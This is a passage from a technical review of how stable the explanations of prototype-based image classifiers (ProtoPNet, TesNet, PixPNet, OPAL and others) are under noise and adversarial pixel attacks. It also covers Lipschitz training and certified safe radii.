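L = (1/Z²) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(|tᵢⱼ(deep) − tᵢⱼ(shallow)| − γ, 0),

where Z is the number of cells and γ, set to 0.1, is the difference that goes unpunished. Suppose the head and the belly have a similarity of 0.2 in the early layer and 0.9 in the last. The pair adds 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the sum. A pair with similarities of 0.50 and 0.45 adds nothing. The early layer serves as a fixed target, so the penalty cannot be lowered by blurring the early layer too.

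The alignment does not shrink the receptive field. The feature vector at a bird's head must differ from the one at its belly as much as it did in the network's early layers, but the head's vector may still depend on the sky.

### Letting a prototype count only for its own species

Huang and colleagues also changed the last layer. In ProtoPNet, a high score for one species' prototype initially counts against all other species. In their example, a chipping sparrow prototype tends to match the wing. A field sparrow has almost the same wing, so training pushes the prototype to match the chipping sparrow's wing and ignore the field sparrow's. They also found that the last stage of ProtoPNet's training can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a good match lowers that species' score.

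The score aggregation module removes the links between species by computing each species' total only from its own prototypes' scores. The total is a weighted average, with learned positive weights that add up to 1. Prototypes of different species may then look alike. With ResNet-34, the average prototype had 3.9 close counterparts in other species without the module and 8.5 with it. The training objective still pushes cells away from other species' prototypes, so the module only partly resolves the conflict.

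Before adding either module, Huang and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's distance with an inner product, as in TesNet, added a penalty that makes the prototypes of one species differ from each other, and changed some training settings. The table shows the stability score after each step. This score is the share of cases in which a prototype keeps its labelled parts under noise.

| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
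|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 56.7 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 66.3 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 61.5 |
| With score aggregation | 69.9 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 66.6 |
| With alignment as well | 72.1 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 |

The revision accounted for most of the improvement in stability with the two ResNets, but it lowered stability with VGG-19 and barely changed it with DenseNet-121. The two modules increased stability in every case, score aggregation by an average of 3.5 points and alignment by 3.8. Neither reduced accuracy. With ResNet-34, accuracy rose from 79.2 per cent for ProtoPNet to 82.3 after the revision, 83.6 with score aggregation and 84.0 with both modules.

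Alignment clearly makes the two patterns of similarity agree more closely, as its penalty is meant to. Measured agreement rose from 12.4 to 70.8 per cent for ResNet-34 and from 15.9 to 47.1 per cent for DenseNet-121. But DenseNet-121 gained more stability from the module, 6.1 points against 2.2 for ResNet-34. Better agreement with the early layer therefore does not translate directly into steadier matches, at least across backbones.

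Huang and colleagues' design may also have a drawback. Carmichael and colleagues point out that it omits the projection stage, so its prototypes need not match any real training patch.

### Does TesNet owe its steadiness to its similarity function?

TesNet was much harder to disturb than ProtoPNet in the misalignment benchmark, which attacks the pixels outside the box. Unlike ProtoPNet, TesNet is trained with two penalties. One keeps the prototypes of a species at right angles to each other, and the other separates the species' subspaces, the sets of directions their prototypes span. TesNet also scores a cell by projecting the cell's vector onto the prototype, which measures how far the vector extends in the prototype's direction. To find out what made TesNet harder to disturb, Sacha and colleagues retrained it without the penalties.

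| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change (places) | Accuracy before the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 |
| TesNet without the right-angle penalty | 16.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 80.0 |
| TesNet without either penalty | 15.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 80.6 |

TesNet stayed just as steady without them, so Sacha and colleagues cautiously suggest that the projection is mainly responsible. They inferred this by elimination and did not test ProtoPNet with the projection or TesNet with the distance, so another difference between the two models could be the cause.

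Part of the gap in activation change may also come from how the scores are calculated. If all vectors have length 1, the projection equals the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose noise doubles a cell's distance from the prototype from 0.1 to 0.2. ProtoPNet's score then falls from 4.6 to 3.3, a loss of 29 per cent, while the cosine falls from 0.995 to 0.980, a loss of 1.5 per cent. The same movement in the latent space therefore causes a percentage loss almost twenty times as large under ProtoPNet's formula.

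A change of scale cannot explain the difference in location so easily. For vectors of length 1, the cell nearest to a prototype also has the highest cosine, so swapping the formula in a finished network would not move any best match. Any benefit must come from training with the projection or from differences in the vectors' lengths. The gap in location change was 20 points on cars and 8 on birds with ResNet-34, but only 3 on birds with VGG-16. Something in TesNet seems to keep the matches in place, though how much it helps depends on the images and the backbone.

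Huang and colleagues' results are similar. Their revised ProtoPNet comes closest to the missing experiment, although it changed more than the formula. With VGG-19, it was less stable than the original, and TesNet also scored slightly lower than ProtoPNet under random noise (58.2 against 60.4). The evidence supports using projection with ResNets, but doesn't show that it helps with every backbone.

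### Restricting what a cell can see

In most earlier models, a cell can depend on the whole photograph, so Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet to restrict each cell's receptive field, the area of the image it depends on. PixPNet does this by cutting the backbone off at an earlier layer, where the receptive field is still small. To choose the layer, they trained several backbones on a small subset of ImageNet, measured accuracy at various depths, and kept the cuts with the best accuracy for a given receptive field size.

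PixPNet also replaces the enlarged activation map. It calculates exactly which pixels can influence a cell and displays that region. Where regions overlap, each pixel takes the highest similarity of any cell that depends on it. The last layer adds up the ten scores of each species without weights, so a user can check the whole sum for the predicted species.

With VGG-13 cut at its fourth pooling layer, a cell away from the edges depends on a square of 76 by 76 pixels, roughly the size of a bird's head in many photographs. Carmichael and colleagues compared the new map with the enlarged one by starting from random pixels and restoring the real ones in each map's order of importance. The new map was a much better guide to what the match depends on. With this backbone, the similarity score recovered after 13.0 per cent of the pixels were restored in the new map's order, compared with 84.1 per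 cent in the enlarged map's order.

The table gives their results for five versions. It lists stability twice, once with the box placed by their method and once with the box placed by enlarging the activation map.

| Backbone, cut after | Average field (% of photograph) | Accuracy | Stability, new placement | Stability, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 41.8 |
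| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8 | 77.1 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5 | 78.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 51.6 | 42.4 |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 46.0 |

Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet improves interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. That is fair for wide receptive fields, but a field that covers 70 per cent of the photograph is hardly a part. Reducing the field from 70 to about 10 per cent lowers accuracy by almost five percentage points. The drop is more than six points from their most accurate version, which has a field of 100 per cent and reaches 81.8 per cent. PixPNet's accuracy deserves some allowance because they did not crop the photographs to the bird and used separate images for tuning. They found that the published code of ProtoPNet and its successors used test accuracy to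 guide training.

The paper describes the loss of stability with narrower fields as marginal, although stability differs by 19 points between the first and last rows. Much of this difference seems to come from how the box is placed, because stability hardly varies with field size in the final column, which uses the enlarged map. Placement may matter because a wide field extends beyond the photograph, so only part of it is visible. If the box is centred on the visible part, the boxes for all seven columns of the VGG-19 grid lie within 74 pixels of each other, instead of 192. A match could then jump across the whole grid while its box moved only a little.

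Restricting receptive fields therefore limits which pixels can affect a cell's score, but it does not guarantee that a prototype stays on the same part. An edit to the sky cannot alter the score of a cell whose receptive field contains only the head, but it can still create a better match in the sky and move the prototype there.

### Encoding each part alone

The transformers in recent prototype models have no small receptive field to restore, because every patch exchanges information with every other through self-attention. *Keeping Parts Honest* measures the effect of this exchange on accuracy by encoding each explained region with all other patches removed from the input. On bird images, ProtoViT's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 0.7 per cent. The accuracy of a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone fell from 82.9 to 42.6 per cent, and recovered only to 54.3 per cent after retraining under the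 same restriction.

Another test replaced a part's own pixels with a uniform colour, and ProtoViT still credited the part with 82.5 per cent of its former evidence. This suggests another explanation for its good results in the misalignment benchmark. If the evidence for a head is spread over the whole photograph, enough of it may remain after an attack on the surroundings to keep the score steady, but that score would not measure the head alone.

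IsoPartFormer, the model that the paper proposes, avoids this by design.

1. It separates the object from its background and divides it into six parts, each with finer sub-parts, using the features of a frozen transformer. Nobody has to label the parts.
2. It passes the patches of each part through the transformer alone, with their positions measured from the centre of the part.
3. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, it runs the two parts' intermediate vectors together through the last four of the transformer's 40 blocks. This recovers evidence that only the combination provides.
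4. It compares each part and each pair with the prototypes of every species, using cosine similarity, and adds the weighted results.

To check that the parts were isolated from one another, the researchers replaced one part of an object with the same part from an image of another class. On datasets of closely related classes, the evidence from the replaced part favoured the new class in 57 to 80 per cent of cases and the original class in at most 0.5 per cent. The contribution of every other part changed by no more than 0.044. A user who doubts a head match can therefore replace the head and see how its evidence changes, with little effect on the rest of the explanation.

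Isolation reduced accuracy only slightly, by between 0.7 and 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars compared with the same model under full attention. The main version still reached 91.9 per cent on birds.

IsoPartFormer's stability score was 93.4, against 79.3 for the strongest competitor. Isolation probably contributed little to this. The model finds its parts on frozen features before it isolates them, so isolation cannot change their locations, and the ablation results do not include stability. The way the model locates a part is a more likely cause. ProtoPNet's best match can jump between two cells with nearly equal similarity scores, whereas IsoPartFormer assigns every patch of the object to the most likely part, so noise would mostly shift a few patches along the borders. The main version also uses a much larger transformer than the competitor, which may also help.

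### Fixed prototypes that compete for each cell

*OPAL* attributes the problem to a different aspect of the original design. ProtoPNet learns its prototypes while the backbone is still changing the latent space around them, and several prototypes can settle on the same feature. OPAL fixes the prototypes in advance as directions in the latent space. Each species has five, all at right angles to each other and to those of other species. Training changes only the backbone and one small layer.

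For 200 bird species, the small layer gives each cell 1,000 values, one per prototype. A softmax turns these into shares that add up to 1, so a cell cannot match two prototypes strongly at once. The network keeps each prototype's highest share across the cells and scales the list of 1,000 shares to length 1. It then chooses the species whose reference vector is nearest. That vector gives equal weight to the species' five prototypes and none to the others. If all the evidence for a species comes from one prototype, the similarity is only 45 per cent (1/√5) of what it would be if the evidence were spread evenly over the five.

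In the ablation, the five prototypes of a species found their best matches in about two different cells of an average bird photograph without the softmax competition, and in almost five with it. The paper reports this as a fall in collapse from 77.3 to 1.7 per cent. Accuracy on birds also rose, from 82.0 to 85.6 per cent. The fixed directions matter too, since a version with neither them nor the softmax reached only 77.1 per cent.

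These figures show that the prototypes cover different places, but five prototypes could match five parts of a clean photograph and all move when noise is added. The ablations in *Keeping Parts Honest* and *OPAL* do not measure stability again after removing a component. OPAL ranks second for stability among the prototype models in its own comparison on birds, which is encouraging but does not show what makes it stable. It also has no projection stage, so no training patch defines its prototypes.

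### Which noise, and which attacker?

Carmichael and colleagues used the same Gaussian noise as Huang and colleagues (σ = 0.2). *Keeping Parts Honest* follows Huang and colleagues' procedure without restating the noise level, and *OPAL* reports its stability results in a supplement. Even when the noise is the same, scores from different papers are hard to compare because the backbones, cropping and box placement differ.

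There is less evidence about adversarial attacks. It consists of Huang and colleagues' PGD test and the misalignment benchmark, which leaves the pixels inside the box unchanged. The main experiments on PixPNet, IsoPartFormer and OPAL include no adversarial attack on the explanations.

An attacker who knew these designs would have an obvious target in each. Against PixPNet, the attacker would need to edit only the receptive field of one stomach cell. Even the narrow field of 76 by 76 pixels contains 17,328 adjustable colour values. In OPAL, a prototype's share of a cell falls whenever any of the other 999 values rises, so the attacker could weaken a match by raising any of them. With IsoPartFormer, the natural target is the division into parts, which happens before isolation. An edit outside a part is guaranteed not to affect that part's score only if the borders between parts stay where they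 are. If a change to the background moved them, the head's score could change because the model had assigned the head different patches. The swap test does not cover this case, since it replaces one part with another of the same kind and is not designed to mislead the step that draws the borders.

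## Can the stability of an explanation be guaranteed?

Tests alone cannot prove that an explanation is stable. A guarantee has to show that no change to the image up to a certain size can disturb the explanation, including changes that no known attack would find. For some prototype classifiers, researchers have proved such guarantees for the predicted class, and the same reasoning extends to the ranking of the prototypes.

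### A safe radius without a backbone

The simplest prototype classifier has no backbone. It stores whole images as prototypes and predicts that a new image belongs to the class of the nearest prototype, using the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.

Suppose the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance 2 and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance 5. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by a distance r changes its distance to any prototype by at most r. The right prototype is then at most 2 + r away and every wrong one at least 5 − r away. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as 2 + r is less than 5 − r, which means for any r below 1.5. In general,

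safe radius = (d⁻ − d⁺)/2,

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. This quantity is called the hypothesis margin. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, credit the guarantee to Saralajew and colleagues (2020) and show that its proof needs only the triangle inequality. The classifier computes both distances anyway, so the guarantee costs almost nothing.

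The hypothesis margin is often much too cautious. It allows for an image that moves directly away from one prototype and directly towards the other at the same time, which is possible only if the image lies on the line between them. With Euclidean distances, the points equally far from two prototypes form a flat surface, and the distance from the image to that surface is

(d⁻² − d⁺²)/(2D),

where D is the distance between the prototypes. For distances of 2 and 5, this gives 1.5 if the prototypes are 7 apart, but 2.1 if they are 5 apart.

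Voráček and Hein trained a classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its average hypothesis margin was 0.39, while the smallest change that could alter the prediction had an average length of 1.99. The flat-surface formula gave 1.86, which is much closer. For the earlier model of Saralajew and colleagues, the hypothesis margin was enough to prove that 34.4 per cent of test digits were classified correctly and safe from any change of length 1.58. An exact calculation raised this to 67.1 per cent for the same model. A low guaranteed figure can therefore result from a weak proof, even when the classifier is fairly robust.

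### Why a deep backbone breaks the guarantee

Comparing images pixel by pixel works for centred digits but poorly for photographs. The model of Saralajew and colleagues classified only 48.6 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. Networks such as ProtoPNet measure distances in the latent space instead, so a safe radius of 1.5 applies to movements of the latent vector and does not guarantee stability under small pixel changes. An unconstrained backbone could turn a pixel change of length 0.01 into a latent movement of 2, which exceeds that radius.

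Voráček and Hein built a classifier that shows the problem. It compares images by LPIPS, the measure of visual similarity mentioned earlier, which uses the features of a fixed deep network. The classifier reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they proved that 40.5 per cent of the test images were safe from any change up to a set LPIPS distance. But when they attacked it with pixel changes, its accuracy fell to 49 per cent at a limit of 1/255 and to zero at 8/255.

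The proof was still correct. Any attack that changed the class of an image with a proven safe radius must have moved the image further than that radius in LPIPS, a measure designed to follow human perception. So tiny pixel changes produced large LPIPS distances.

### Dividing the radius by the Lipschitz constant

A backbone has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between their inputs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use this constant to turn a guarantee about the latent space into one about pixels. If the prediction is safe for every latent movement up to ε, it is also safe for every pixel change of length up to ε/L, because such a change moves the latent vector by at most L × ε/L = ε. The constant only has to hold for changes to the image in question, not between all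 pairs of images.

With latent distances of 2 and 5, ε is 1.5. If L is 10, the prediction is safe for pixel changes of length up to 0.15, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to changing about 1,460 of the 150,528 colour values in one of ProtoPNet's photographs by one level each. Hoffmann and colleagues' attack can change every value by up to 8 levels, a total length of 12.2. To guarantee the prediction against that attack with the same ε, L would have to be about 0.12.

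Training has to keep similar images close together in the latent space while keeping the classes apart, because a small L is not enough on its own. Halving every latent vector halves L, but it also halves the distances between the prototypes and the image, so ε/L stays the same. A backbone that maps every image to the same point has an L of 0 but cannot classify anything.

### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

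Khan and colleagues train the backbone in this way:

1. Add Gaussian noise to each training image to make a slightly different copy.
2. Pass both versions through the backbone, and measure the distance between the two images and the distance between their latent vectors.
3. Add a penalty if the latent distance is more than L times the image distance. The penalty is the squared latent distance minus L² times the squared image distance.
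4. Train the backbone on this penalty together with the usual penalty for wrong answers.

With L set to 0.032 and a typical noise length of 2.8 on MNIST, the penalty applies when the latent vector moves by more than about 0.09. Using this penalty takes much less computation than adversarial training.

After training the backbone, they freeze it and fit one prototype per class with generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ). They store the prototypes as images and pass them through the backbone. For comparison, they also fit two classifiers without prototypes.

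On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the constrained backbone kept 52.9 per cent accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.20 per pixel, while all the models with ordinary backbones had fallen close to zero. This limit allows each pixel to change by up to 51 levels, which is easy to see. The table shows how the constraint affected the prototype classifier on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The third column gives the average length of the smallest class-altering change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

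| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%), ordinary → constrained | Length of change needed, ordinary → constrained | Noisy pairs that still broke the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 → 98.1 | 1.57 → 2.93 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2 → 76.5 | 0.194 → 0.194 | 95 |
| Imagenette | 76.4 → 67.2 | 0.387 → 0.414 | 55 |

The benefit was clear on digits but much smaller on photographs. On Imagenette, the small gain was within the variation between runs, and accuracy fell by nine points. On CIFAR-10, the constrained prototype classifier had an advantage under PGD but showed none under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

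Khan and colleagues call their robustness empirical rather than certified because the training discourages violations of the limit but does not prevent them, as the last column shows. Dividing by 0.032 would therefore not give a valid safe radius.

Random noise also reveals little about the worst case. On MNIST, the backbone multiplied the length of the noise by 0.028 on average, which is below the limit. But L has to hold in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. If the backbone were a linear map from 784 pixels to 16 latent values, it would stretch a change in its most sensitive direction between 7 and 28 times as much as typical noise, so L would lie between about 0.2 and 0.8. The true L is very hard to compute, even for a network with only two layers.

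The tests may also overstate the robustness, because Khan and colleagues ran each attack from a single starting point and left AutoAttack for future work. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* by Khalid and Paaßen, used L = 1 and tested only the fast gradient sign method. Khan and colleagues later found that limits above about 0.7 have almost no effect on training. They also report a mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1, where the attack targeted the Lipschitz penalty as well as the classifier, which made the model look much more robust than it was. They do not say whether this mistake affected the published results.

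Designers can avoid sampling by building the limit into the network's layers. Voráček and Hein compare their classifier with a network of orthogonal convolutions, which do not enlarge distances. That network classified 98.1 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, and 61.0 per cent of them were provably safe from changes of length 1.58. Such a backbone would give a prototype classifier a valid L, but results on digits do not show that it could distinguish 200 bird species.

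### From a stable class to a stable ranking

Khan and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the predicted class stays the same under small enough latent movements. This also guarantees that the nearest prototype stays the same in their classifier, which has one prototype per class, but not in classifiers with several per class. For example, two prototypes of the right class might be at distances 2.0 and 2.1 from the image in latent space, with the nearest wrong one at distance 5. The class is then safe for latent movements up to 1.5, but a movement of just over 0.05 could swap the two closest prototypes.

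ProtoPNet adds up many scores, so the hypothesis margin does not apply to its predicted class. But the triangle inequality can still guarantee a stable ranking of its prototypes. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from these papers.

Suppose prototype p is at distance 2.0 from its nearest cell and prototype q is at distance 2.4 from its own. If no cell's vector moves by more than r, p's distance is at most 2.0 + r and q's is at least 2.4 − r. p's distance therefore stays smaller than q's as long as r is below 0.2, which is half the difference between the two distances. If L is 10, this holds for every pixel change of length below 0.02. The order of their ProtoPNet similarity scores then stays the same too.

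This radius allows a change of one level in only 26 colour values, so resaving the photograph as a JPEG would almost certainly exceed it.

The same argument applies to the location of a match. If a prototype is at distance 0.8 from its closest cell and 1.0 from the next closest, the best match stays in the same cell as long as every cell's vector moves by less than 0.1. The score also stays within a known range if the distance changes by at most r.

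A user may only need the explanation to keep showing the same prototypes, in any order. Suppose the four nearest prototypes are at distances 2.0, 2.4, 2.5 and 3.5, and the explanation shows the first three. Their order is guaranteed only for latent movements below 0.05, half the smallest gap among them. The same three prototypes stay on the list for any movement below 0.5, half the gap between the third and the fourth. Guaranteeing the set is much easier here, and it may be enough if the second and third prototypes both show a wing.

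### Facts that are enough to fix the class

A stable list of prototypes is still misleading if it leaves out part of the reason for the decision. Soria and colleagues, whose penguin example showed this problem, propose abductive latent explanations as a remedy. Such an explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent vectors chosen so that every image for which those facts hold gets the same predicted class.

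Their simplest method starts with the highest similarity score and adds the next highest until the class is certain. After each addition, it works out the worst case for the predicted class. The scores on the list are fixed, and each remaining score can be anything from 0 to the lowest score on the list. The penguin example has these scores and weights:

| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
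|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins with these scores. If the list contains only the royal beak, the other scores could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the first three prototypes all score 8 and the royal crests score 0, so the emperor penguin wins by 216 to 120. The method then adds the neck patch, with its score of 3. No remaining score can exceed 3, so the royal penguin wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81, and these two scores are a sufficient explanation.

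The neck patch belongs on the list even though it is evidence for the other species, the emperor penguin. Its low score shows that the evidence for that species is too weak to change the result.

Two other methods use the geometry of the latent space. They rely on known distances between individual cells and prototypes, and one known distance limits many others. If a cell is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from B. A second known distance limits the cell's position further. If A and B are 5 apart and a cell is 3 from A and 4 from B, the cell lies within 2.4 of a known point on the line between them. Adding more distances can shrink this region but never enlarge it.

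These methods add distances until the class is certain, then try to remove each one. The resulting set contains no unnecessary distance, although a different set might be smaller.

### How long the lists become

For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB-200-2011, the score method needed 217 prototypes on average when the prediction was correct and 352 when it was wrong. The method based on the triangle inequality needed 671 cell–prototype distances for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones. On photographs of cars, the score method needed 12 prototypes for correct predictions and 141 for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could signal that the prediction is uncertain.

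*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the methods to models that do not use ProtoPNet's distance. PIP-Net's design makes this easy, because if one prototype has a share of 0.8 in a cell, no other can have more than 0.2. The table gives the average results of the score method on CUB-200-2011. The Gaussian model is a version of ProtoPNet in which each prototype has its own spread as well as a position.

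| Model | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes needed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian model | 81.4 | 95 | 0.3 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 0.2 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 2.1 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 1.0 |

A user could realistically look through 18 prototypes, but not 314. The lists also vary widely in length. PIP-Net's standard deviation is 38, more than twice the average, which suggests that most of its lists are short and a few are very long. The geometric methods are much slower. For ProtoPNet, the one that narrows down a cell's position averaged about 41 minutes per image, and neither method finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian model.

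### Do the latent facts cover pixel changes?

An abductive latent explanation holds for every image with the same latent facts, however different its pixels are. But even slight noise normally changes the scores a little, so the facts no longer hold exactly. Soria and colleagues do not calculate how far the pixels can change before this happens. Their guarantee also covers only the class, not the explanation, so a noisy copy of an image could have a different list of sufficient facts.

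Replacing exact scores with ranges would make the facts less fragile. In the penguin example, the royal penguin wins whenever the royal beak scores at least 7 and no other prototype scores above 3.1. In the worst case, its total is 85.5 against 83.7. This explanation would remain true and sufficient as long as noise kept the scores within those ranges. A Lipschitz constant could turn the ranges into a safe radius in pixel space.

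That radius can be extremely small. If the scores came from ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001, a cell would have to move only about 0.012 closer to a prototype to raise its score from 3.0 to 3.1. With L = 10, the guarantee would cover pixel changes of length up to 0.0012, which is smaller than a one-level change in a single colour value.
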